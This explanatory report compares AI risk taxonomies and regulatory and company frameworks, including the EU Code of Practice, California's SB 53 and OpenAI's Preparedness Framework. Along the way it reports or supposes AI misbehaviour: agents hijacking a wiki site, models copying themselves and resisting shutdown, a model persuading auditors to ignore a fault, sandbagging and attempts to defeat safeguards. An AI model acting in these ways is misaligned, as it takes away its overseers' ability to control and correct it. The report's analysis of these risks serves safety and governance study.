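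Sorting risks by their nearest cause works less well for other kinds of manipulation. If a companion chatbot encourages a lonely user to withdraw from friends, the nearest cause is the chatbot's message. Focusing on that message obscures the company's earlier decision to reward engagement, which may be the easiest thing to change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the same objection to the older division into accident and misuse. When people gradually lose trust in information, there may be no single nearest cause. The rule also can't be used to tell whether a risk is theoretical, because a lack of evidence isn't a cause.

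If a risk could have **several labels**, manipulation would be systemic, malicious and theoretical at once. Tang and colleagues allow this kind of overlap when they classify the risks of AI systems that carry out scientific research. They sort the risks by the user's intent, the scientific field and what the harm affects, and note that a misinformation campaign could also concern a particular chemical.

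If manipulation has several labels, people can find it by searching under any of them. But the labels don't show which part of the risk each one describes, so a reader might conclude that AI scams are theoretical. Totals also become harder to interpret because the categories can add up to more than 100%. If 100 risks have 150 labels between them, 50% can be malicious and 60% systemic. And if a company has separate teams for fraud, product design and long-term risks, each may assume that another is dealing with manipulation.

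**Separate criteria** avoid this problem by recording the source, the intent and the evidence independently, as in the faceted classifications described earlier. Manipulation then has to be divided into more specific cases:

| Case | Source | Intent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scammer uses a chatbot to talk a victim into paying | A person who uses the model | Harm to the victim for gain | Documented incidents |
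| A companion chatbot makes a user dependent | Training and product design | No harm intended | Early studies with mixed results |
| People stop trusting information | Wide spread of AI content | Mixed | Mostly argument |
| An AI system talks its auditors into ignoring a fault | The model's own behaviour | No person intends it | Argument, plus related behaviour in laboratories |

This approach is the most informative of the three. It shows, for instance, that a company could block the scammer's account but would need to change its product to help the dependent user. It also keeps a case in the same category when the evidence changes.

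The main drawback is the extra work. Giving each of 50 risks one category takes 50 decisions. Splitting each risk into four cases and answering three questions about each case takes 600, with more opportunities for people to disagree. Some questions also don't suit some risks. Chin writes "variable" when a dimension isn't specifically relevant to a risk, which is honest but doesn't help someone who wants to sort by that dimension. The extra effort is probably worthwhile for a database that many people will search, but it is harder to justify for a two-page briefing.

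### The case for a simple scheme

Bengio and colleagues write that their three categories of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive" but provide a structured way to analyse different mechanisms of harm. On this view, overlap is not a flaw as long as the categories help people understand how the harm comes about.

A written report also has to put each subject somewhere, but it can use cross-references to show where subjects overlap. The discussion of manipulation, for example, refers readers to the sections on human autonomy and loss of control, with a note that much of the evidence applies there too. Handling the overlap this way keeps the list short enough to remember.

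The solution works only if readers follow the references. Someone who reads only the executive summary will find manipulation under malicious use, with no mention of chatbots that mislead people because of how companies designed them. A minister who relied on that summary might fund the police and overlook rules on product design.

The defence also works less well for the division into systemic, malicious and theoretical risks. Malicious use, malfunctions and wide deployment are ways harm can happen, whereas "theoretical" means only that nobody has seen the harm yet. A novice's biological weapon and an AI system that escapes control are both theoretical, but their mechanisms have little in common. The weapon might call for checks on who buys laboratory materials, and the AI system for better ways to monitor such systems and shut them down.

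## What do the three categories leave out?

The three categories have no clear place for unintended, local harm, such as a bereaved passenger losing money because an airline's chatbot invented a discount. If "systemic" means societal, this harm fits none of them. If the term also covers inherent risks, the passenger's loss falls in the same category as mass unemployment, though the two need different remedies. The airline can correct its chatbot and refund him, but correcting a model wouldn't restore lost jobs.

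Single accidents are one of several gaps. Some harms have no label at all, and others have one that hides how they come about.

### Why other schemes include malfunctions

Bengio and colleagues put errors like the invented discount under malfunctions. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists some of their examples, such as flawed code and misleading medical advice, and notes that no combination of current methods prevents every failure. These errors can cause harm even when a model isn't widely used. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, users who don't check the output can suffer physical or psychological harm, legal liability or financial loss.

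A category for malfunctions also gives someone a reason to count small errors. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day, and 1 answer in 10,000 costs the user £50. Each victim sees only their own loss, but with 100 victims a day, the losses add up to about £1.8 million a year.

AI agents make the category more important because they act with less supervision. An agent that gets a flight detail wrong may buy the ticket before the traveller can notice the mistake.

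Some schemes have no separate category for malfunctions. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group that advised on applying the EU AI Act in Spain, used only two categories. "Adversarial" risks come from the direct action of an agent, either a person or a misaligned AI system, and "structural" risks come from wide or high-impact deployment. The group merged accident and misuse because a cyberattack can look much the same whoever starts it. It put faulty automation of critical processes under structural risks, with nuclear command as the extreme example. In 1983, a Soviet warning system registered sunlight as a missile, and the officer on duty prevented a counterattack by waiting for more evidence. This scheme covers an error in nuclear command, but the bereaved passenger's case still fits neither category well.

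### The debate over accident and misuse

A category for malfunctions doesn't cover harm that occurs when the technology works and nobody is malicious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural perspective for such cases. Krueger went further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), arguing that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change.

Krueger objected to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only two options. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the disaster coming, which excuses developers who ignored an obvious danger. "Misuse" suggests that someone wanted the disaster, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks the more likely culprits are somewhat selfish people who accept a small risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

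Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" often assigns blame. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to ask developers to be more careful without changing the incentives that reward carelessness.

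Steven Byrnes defended a narrower distinction, between AI that does what its designers intended and AI that does something they never wanted. He found it useful because newcomers often assume that warnings about AI are about villains. But he agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything, and gave the example of two countries that each use a powerful AI system to win a war, in which the fighting kills everyone. Both systems do what their side asked, and neither side has to be malicious.

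Much of this argument is about what "intended" means. Krueger's post includes a slide on legal degrees of blame, and lawyers commonly distinguish several between a deliberate act and a pure accident:

| Degree | A developer whose model causes a disaster |
|---|---|
| Intention | Wanted the disaster |
| Oblique intention | Didn't want it, but knew it would almost certainly follow |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance and went ahead |
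| Negligence | Didn't know, but should have |
| Accident | Could not reasonably have known |

The table separates the first row from the rest by whether malice is involved, so it groups a reckless developer with an unlucky one. Krueger's selfish developers belong mainly in the third row.

Incentives can push people towards the risks in any of these rows. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Krueger recommended, therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. On this view, it is useful to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, but it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The causes are often mixed. In the Uber crash, competition gave the engineers a motive to switch off the brake, but they still made the decision.

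### A race between two developers

Suppose two companies will share £10 billion in profit from a new kind of model. Each can spend six months testing its model or release it immediately. The table shows one company's profit:

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests first | £5 billion | £2 billion |
| Company releases now | £8 billion | £5 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns £3 billion more by releasing now. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and earn £5 billion each, the same as if both had tested. Grey and Segerie describe this pattern, in which all the companies invest less in safety than they would like and their relative positions hardly change.

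If two untested releases each add a 5% chance of an accident that does £80 billion of damage, the public bears an expected loss of about £8 billion. This risk is theoretical before the accident and might be labelled "systemic" afterwards if the damage spread widely. Neither label covers the race that led to the untested releases, so the three categories can classify the accident but omit its cause.

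Competition doesn't always make products less safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. If each company had to pay for its own accidents, it would lose £4 billion on average by releasing early and gain only £3 billion, so both would test. But a company worth £20 billion can't pay for an £80 billion accident. It can lose at most £20 billion, so a 5% chance of an accident gives it an expected loss of £1 billion, and it would still release early.

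The same paper notes that competition often works through other mechanisms and is not a separate starting event. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly places "unsafe development races" among hazardous social conditions, which make several kinds of disaster more likely. For example, a team in a hurry finds it harder to set up security against an unauthorised release.

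There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away, but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

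The data supported none of the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Further analysis of 338 players suggested that the state of the race mattered more. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. In the fullest model, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds about 1.8-fold for a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks.

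These findings fit the structural account, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company can put other people in danger. The experiment can't show whether endangering others would make the company's managers more or less careful.

### Authorised and careless users

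A police force might buy face recognition software to find missing children and later use it, legally, to identify people at a demonstration. The police are authorised users and may believe they are protecting the public. Whether this use counts as malicious depends on how the person classifying the risk views the police.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* explains how harm from AI can grow without malice or incompetence. AI increases the benefit of surveillance, so more organisations find it worthwhile. If one official can read 1,000 messages a day, a government needs 1,000 officials to read a million a day. If a model can do the reading, the government needs only a few people to check the results, which leaves far fewer officials in a position to object.

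AI may also concentrate power by making large companies easier to coordinate, which would help big firms outgrow small ones and lead to more monopolies. Widespread surveillance and monopoly would both be classed as "systemic" risks, a label that obscures the fact that particular people decided to use the technology and benefit from it. It also obscures a drawback of safety research, because a government with bad aims can do more harm with an AI system that reliably follows orders.

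Careless use is a clearer omission. A clerk who pastes a bank's records into a public chatbot may unintentionally do real harm to only a few customers. A category for malfunctions wouldn't cover this either, because the chatbot worked properly. Slattery and colleagues have a subdomain for overreliance and unsafe use, which includes trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency. The three categories cover carelessness only when it is common enough to affect society.

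### Many agents, and AI as a possible victim

Two AI agents can cause a problem that neither would cause alone. Suppose one shop's agent prices a book 30% above a rival's price, and the rival's agent prices it 1% below the first shop's. Each round multiplies the price by 1.3 × 0.99, or about 1.29, so after ten rounds a £20 book costs about £249. A test of either agent alone would find no fault, because each follows its rule correctly.

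Slattery and colleagues divide multi-agent risks into those that come from incentives, such as collusion, and those that come from how the systems connect, such as failures that spread from one to the next. Agents can also cooperate in ways their developers didn't plan, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. The three categories don't cover the overpriced book, because the harm is small, real and unintended. A market-wide failure would count as systemic, but an engineer couldn't learn from that label that the agents need to be tested together.

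The "theoretical" category doesn't suit questions about the moral status of AI systems well. If a system could suffer, developers might harm it by the way they train or use it. This risk seems theoretical because nobody has shown that any AI system can suffer. A theoretical risk is supposed to lose that label once someone observes the harm, but there is no agreed way to observe suffering in a machine, so the harm could already be happening while the risk still looks theoretical.

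A definition of harm can exclude risks to AI welfare before anyone assigns them to a category. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate the severity of 24 risks, including risks to AI welfare. None of the study's ten areas of harm included harm to AI systems, so the researchers told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. The experts found this difficult, and the researchers left the result out of their main chart.

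### What the literature covers

Of the 74 general taxonomies in the MIT repository, more than 75% cover AI system safety, and more than 75% cover socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7% cover multi-agent risks, and two (3%) cover AI welfare and rights. The average taxonomy covers 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains.

Multi-agent risks and AI welfare both belong to the AI system safety domain, one of the two domains that most documents cover. A government that checked its list of risks against only the seven main headings would think the list covered safety, even if it left out both of these risks. The same could happen with the three categories, which are even broader.

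Low coverage doesn't show that a risk is small. A new risk has had less time to enter the literature. Slattery and colleagues also left out papers about a single kind of risk, so a large specialist literature on AI welfare would not raise the 3%.

Competition between developers and concentrated power don't fit the three labels well, but experts expected both to be among the five most severe risks without new safeguards. This finding comes from a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which 272 experts rated the likelihood and severity of 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave anonymous ratings, saw one another's reasons and could then change their answers. Even with practical safeguards, they gave each risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years.

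These percentages are the experts' beliefs and are hard to take literally. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71%. The experts may have counted the same disaster under several headings, and $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. The study is still good evidence that experts worry about some risks that few taxonomies mention.

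### What ethics and safety researchers leave out

Some gaps exist because researchers work in separate communities. AI ethics researchers mostly study discrimination, privacy violations and other harms from systems in use. AI safety researchers focus on whether advanced systems will behave as intended and whether people can control them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes this as a difference between justice and control.

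Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers by adding work from 35 laboratories and individuals to an earlier collection. They compared the words in the two sets and developed a taxonomy for each field over three rounds. One person then assigned each paper up to three categories based on its title and abstract.

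The ethics taxonomy has 60 detailed risks and the safety taxonomy has 56. Both fields study opaque models, poor benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Other subjects appear almost entirely in one field:

| Mostly in ethics papers | Mostly in safety papers |
|---|---|
| Environmental inequity | AI that improves itself |
| Software that manages workers | Collusion between AI agents |
| Data collection without consent | Tampering with the signals that train an agent |
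| No way to challenge an automated decision | Written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer |

Someone who read only safety papers would probably list theoretical risks in detail but overlook applicants who can't appeal a computer's decision, while a reader of only ethics papers might miss collusion between AI agents.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, which left 163 papers. Only six of those discussed whether many AI systems that are each safe alone are also safe together. More discussed races between developers. These papers largely agreed that competition undermines safety, but disagreed about whether companies and countries can make credible promises to slow down.

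The 95.4% is less bad than it sounds, because a paper on a better way to measure bias may have no reason to discuss loss of control. The scores are also uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers, their agreement with the model had a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for how far papers combined the two fields. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the second check was less independent than the first.

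The choice of papers also affects the result. One of the two ethics conferences is specifically on fairness, accountability and transparency, so its papers were bound to mention fairness often. *Whose Safety?* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its own classification. Its definitions classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics, so its finding that research on race belongs to ethics partly results from those definitions. The paper therefore also counts how often safety papers mention race at all, which doesn't depend on the label.

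### Finding risks that nobody has listed

Asking open questions of people whom the usual searches miss can uncover risks that no taxonomy includes. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI and young people, identified 34 types of risk. The existing YAIR taxonomy fully covered 12 of them, partly covered 16 and omitted 6. The review also found needs with no counterpart in the MIT taxonomy, such as designing companion chatbots so that children can stop using them. Many of the harms arose in relationships around the technology, such as those between children and parents or students and schools, so testing the model alone would not reveal them.

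Two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many risks are missing. Suppose one team finds 40 risks, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's risks. If it also found half of all risks, there are about 60 in total. Together the teams found 50, so about 10 are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. For AI risks the estimate is probably too low, because two teams that read the same papers will overlook the same things.

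Incident reports can reveal a harm that no expert predicted, but rare harms are easy to miss in the totals. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* charts the kinds of harm in the OECD's records up to August 2026 but leaves out any label with a share of 0.5% or less. In a set of 10,000 labels, a new kind of harm could appear 50 times and still be left off the chart. A search for unlisted risks should therefore start with the rarest labels. Incident reports also depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it with AI, which is difficult when the damage builds up slowly.

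An "other" category can also reveal unlisted risks, but only if someone reads the entries regularly. A hospital might find that 6 of 14 incidents filed under "other" involved AI summaries attached to the wrong patient's record, and then create a heading for them. In the MIT repository, some of the risks coded as "other" come from interactions between people and AI, which Slattery and colleagues say existing taxonomies rarely explain.

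Keeping a record of the risks that a team rejects also helps. In a report whose newest references date from 2023, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales set aside "cognitive atrophy" from dependence on AI as too speculative or too limited in scope. Researchers have since measured lost skills among clinicians and students, and Bengio and colleagues now have a heading for human autonomy.

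## What changes when laws and companies choose different categories?

A company's duty to report an event can depend on how it categorises the event. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, Reuters found that people at OpenAI knew about this and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI explained that the activity was not a security incident. It has since started publishing cases of unauthorised AI behaviour, a broader category that could include similar events.

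Laws and company policies attach duties to categories. A developer may have to run tests, add safeguards or delay a release because of a listed risk, but may not have to do anything about an unlisted one.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act gives extra duties to developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which in the Act means large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Act is vague about how to carry out these duties, so 13 independent experts wrote a more detailed General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, public authorities and other groups. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the Code, or in some other way.

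Developers who sign must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The search covers what a model can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings allow it to do. For example, a model might be able to give convincing medical advice, tend to agree with its users, and run inside an app that orders medicines. Each of these could be harmless alone, but together they might endanger many patients. A developer that searches less thoroughly will probably find fewer of these risks and so have fewer to deal with, but it must still deal with the four named ones.

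For each systemic risk, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. Describe how the harm could happen in real conditions.
2. Gather evidence from research, past incidents and tests of the model.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is.
4. Compare the result with a limit that the company set in advance.
5. If the risk is too high, add safeguards and assess it again.

The company should release the model only if every risk is acceptable. METR (2025) published an example document that companies can adapt, with sections on each part of the assessment and on when the company expects its models to reach higher levels of risk.

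Companies choose their own limits. Setting them in advance stops a company from relaxing a limit after its new model fails a test, but not from choosing a generous limit in the first place. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one that already complies or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers' other duties include protecting their models from theft and reporting serious incidents. The public sees fairly little of this work because companies have to publish summaries only in some cases.

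OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. By January 2026, Meta had declined, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed. The Act's duties still apply to companies that don't sign, and the Commission has indicated that it may treat them more strictly.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only a year later. The Commission can now demand documents, test models and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the EU market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to say how strictly the Commission will use these powers.

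### Catastrophic risk in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It deals with "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

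- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Manipulation is not on this list, and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident excludes some very large harms. If criminals used a model to take $1,000 from each of 2 million people in separate scams, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single scam would come near the threshold.

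California's definition also includes the words "without meaningful human oversight." In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Because of that supervision, a similar campaign might fall outside the definition even if it did billions of dollars in damage. Under the EU Code, it would count as cyber offence with or without supervision.

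Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law doesn't set a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model, so it depends more on public disclosure than the EU rules do.

OpenAI wrote one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both the EU and California. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and said that its older Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new framework uses the four named categories from the EU Code and applies the word "systemic" to both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic ones. Its definition gives more than 50 deaths as an example of what it covers, while the Californian law also counts serious injuries. An accident that badly injured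 60 people and killed nobody would therefore reach the law's number but not OpenAI's, though OpenAI's definition might still cover it because the figure is only an example.

### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A disaster that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under California's law but not as severe under this framework.

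A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

| Criterion | What OpenAI must be able to show |
|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a believable path from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests of the capability closely follow the danger |
| Severe | The harm could reach the scale described above |
| Net new | Nobody could do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021 |
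| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can prevent it once the process has begun |

None of these requires the harm to have happened. OpenAI notes that harms that have never occurred may still require significant safeguards, so a theoretical risk can still bring strict duties.

The fixed comparison with 2021 also prevents a series of small increases in marginal risk from hiding a large one.

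The last criterion excludes many gradual harms. For example, if firms slowly stop hiring beginners, a government has time to respond with training or tax changes, so the harm might not qualify even if it affects millions of people.

OpenAI tracks three areas. Each has a "High" threshold, at which a model would significantly increase existing dangers, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it could create a new kind of danger:

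| Tracked area | What a model can do at High | What OpenAI must have at High |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give a novice meaningful help to make a known threat | Strong security, plus safeguards against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important flaws | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when many staff use it |
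| AI self-improvement | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a skilled research engineer would | Strong security |

At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards even while it is developing the model, and it must halt development until it has specified good enough ones. One sign that a model has reached this level in self-improvement is that OpenAI can keep making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

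Five other areas are "Research Categories":

- autonomous action over long periods
- autonomous replication
- deliberately poor performance on tests
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological threats

OpenAI promises to study these dangers, develop better tests and publish summaries where possible. A model doesn't need to pass a threshold in these areas before release, though some results can require stricter safeguards for models rated High in a tracked area.

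OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to its research list partly because outsiders can't fully study nuclear weapons without secret information, so a place on the list doesn't mean that a danger is small. OpenAI kept its general policy of refusing to help with such weapons.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This rule may be realistic, since one company's caution does less good if a dangerous model is already available elsewhere. But if every developer had the same rule, the least careful one could influence how careful the others were.

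### How manipulation left one list and joined another

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm, and that the company would instead rely on rules against political manipulation and on finding and stopping people who broke them.

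Three months later, the EU Code listed harmful manipulation as one of its four named risks. Manipulation then returned as a category in OpenAI's governance framework. The framework sets out three levels of risk, with examples, for each of the other three categories (cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control), but gives no levels for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often more useful than testing beforehand.

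This makes some sense, because an influence campaign is easier to recognise from the behaviour of hundreds of accounts than from one answer in a test. But Hackenburg and colleagues have since measured persuasion quite precisely, so tests before release are possible too. Such tests wouldn't show whether a campaign could reach many people or change an election.

### A model at the Critical level

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, says the company will revise the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment.

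In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the top level of its framework. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The announcement still referred readers to the framework's 2025 update, so Astra seems to have reached the top level before OpenAI finished the revision.

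It is hard to say whether OpenAI followed its rule about halting development. The company wrote the rule and also decides when it has met it. It paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, while many other tasks stayed paused. This was consistent with the rule if the new measures were good enough for a Critical model; otherwise, development should have stopped completely.

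Some of the new safeguards depend less on the type of risk. Automated monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools. The system checks for data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of any of these. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

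OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, groups safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI isolates models from other systems. When staff use a model, the company tests and monitors its behaviour. After public release, safeguards must handle both malicious users and misbehaving models. This grouping makes it harder to overlook the period before release, when the Hugging Face attack happened.

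### What the company policies share

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) serve a similar purpose to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. All three cover help with biological or chemical weapons, and AI that automates much of AI research. They also consider models that act against people's wishes, which Anthropic discusses mainly as sabotage, Google DeepMind as misalignment, and OpenAI through several research categories and its safeguards for tracked categories.

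Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI handles outside its own. None of the three policies has a category for job losses, biased decisions or ordinary invented facts. The companies may work on these problems elsewhere, but the problems don't trigger the strict limits that a dangerous capability does.

| Risk | EU Code | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
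|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Covered | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named | Covered | Research |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Covered if there is no meaningful human oversight | Tracked |
| Loss of control | Named | Covered if the model evades control | Partly tracked, partly research |
| Manipulation | Named | Not covered | Outside the framework |
| Job losses | Not named | Not covered | Outside the framework |

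California's limits on deaths, injuries and damage apply to every risk in its column.

### Autonomous replication under different rules

Researchers have seen models copy themselves in laboratory tests. A developer's duties for such a model vary with the text:

| Text | Where replication belongs | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Loss of control | Assess the risk, and release the model only if the risk is acceptable |
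| SB 53 | Evading control, if it could cause a catastrophe | Publish a plan for managing the risk, follow it and report certain incidents |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Research | Study the danger and improve the tests |
| The same framework, if the model spreads by hacking | Cybersecurity | Add safeguards at High, and halt development at Critical if they are not ready |
| Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies | No main category of its own | Consider it as part of the wider danger from misbehaving models |

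The two rows for OpenAI's framework come from its definition of autonomous replication, which covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, and whose illegal acts add up to severe harm. The definition excludes cases that depend on another tracked capability. A model that breaks into servers to store its copies would therefore be a cybersecurity risk, with strict duties, while one that rents the same servers with money from scams might stay in the research category.

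The distinction prevents OpenAI from counting the same danger twice. But an engineer trying to remove the copies would probably care more about where they are than how the model got the space. OpenAI says it would make replication a tracked category next if the danger becomes clearer.

The governance framework puts the same behaviour in its loss of control category. At the highest of its three levels, a model can gather resources and expand its capacity while people actively try to stop it. OpenAI says a model must not be sold or put into public use if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it describes most of these levels as exploratory. The EU category therefore creates a duty before anyone has settled how to measure the danger.

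Suppose a released model rents servers, makes 500 copies of itself and causes $5 million in damage before its developer removes them. The harm would be far too small to count as severe under OpenAI's definition or catastrophic under California's. Under the EU Code, the developer should still have considered this possibility before the release. The developer might also have to report the event under California law, for instance if the model deceived it in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

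### Do the categories lead to the right safeguards?

Categories work best when the risks in each one need similar safeguards. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on a related question in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They drew up a list of 27 possible measures from a review of earlier proposals and refined it with the help of a workshop. The experts then considered how well each measure would reduce four types of harm mentioned in the EU AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, CBRN risks, and bias and discrimination.

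Some measures had majority support for all four:

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, from the lowest risk area to the highest |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before deployment | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Outside limits on risk that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

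The first three measures did best overall. More than 60% of the experts agreed on them in every area, and more than 40% included each of them in their preferred combination. At least 91% thought any given measure was technically feasible.

This suggests that some safeguards work whatever the category. The same protection can cover an employee who reports a dangerous weapons test and one who reports a biased hiring tool. Support for protecting whistleblowers varied by only 9 percentage points across categories, while support for filters varied by 33. A filter can look for malicious code or the genetic sequence of a virus, but a single unfair rejection letter may contain nothing suspicious.

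The survey measured opinions rather than results, and Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required the measures, companies carried them out well and regulators were competent. Real audits may meet none of these conditions. About 31 of the experts worked in universities and 30 in non-profit organisations, but only 6 came from industry, where people might know more about the practical difficulties.

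Loss of control was not one of the four harms, so the survey can't show whether the same measures would work equally well against it. OpenAI's framework suggests that many of them wouldn't. It lists different safeguards for malicious users and for "misaligned" models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend:

| Against a malicious user | Against a misaligned model |
|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Train it to follow instructions and avoid harm |
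| Check who gets access | Limit what the model itself can reach |
| Watch for suspicious use and stop the user | Watch the model's actions and stop the model |

Checking customers' identities would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, but better isolation might have. Conversely, making a model perfectly obedient would remove much of the danger of misalignment but could make the model more useful to a criminal.

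The two arguments are compatible if measures for finding and reporting problems are separate from measures that block a particular cause. An outside auditor can examine defences against both criminals and misaligned models, but each defence has to suit the cause. OpenAI has started to use more measures for finding and reporting problems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. In September, OpenAI also published six cases of unexpected behaviour and warned that they don't show how common such behaviour is.

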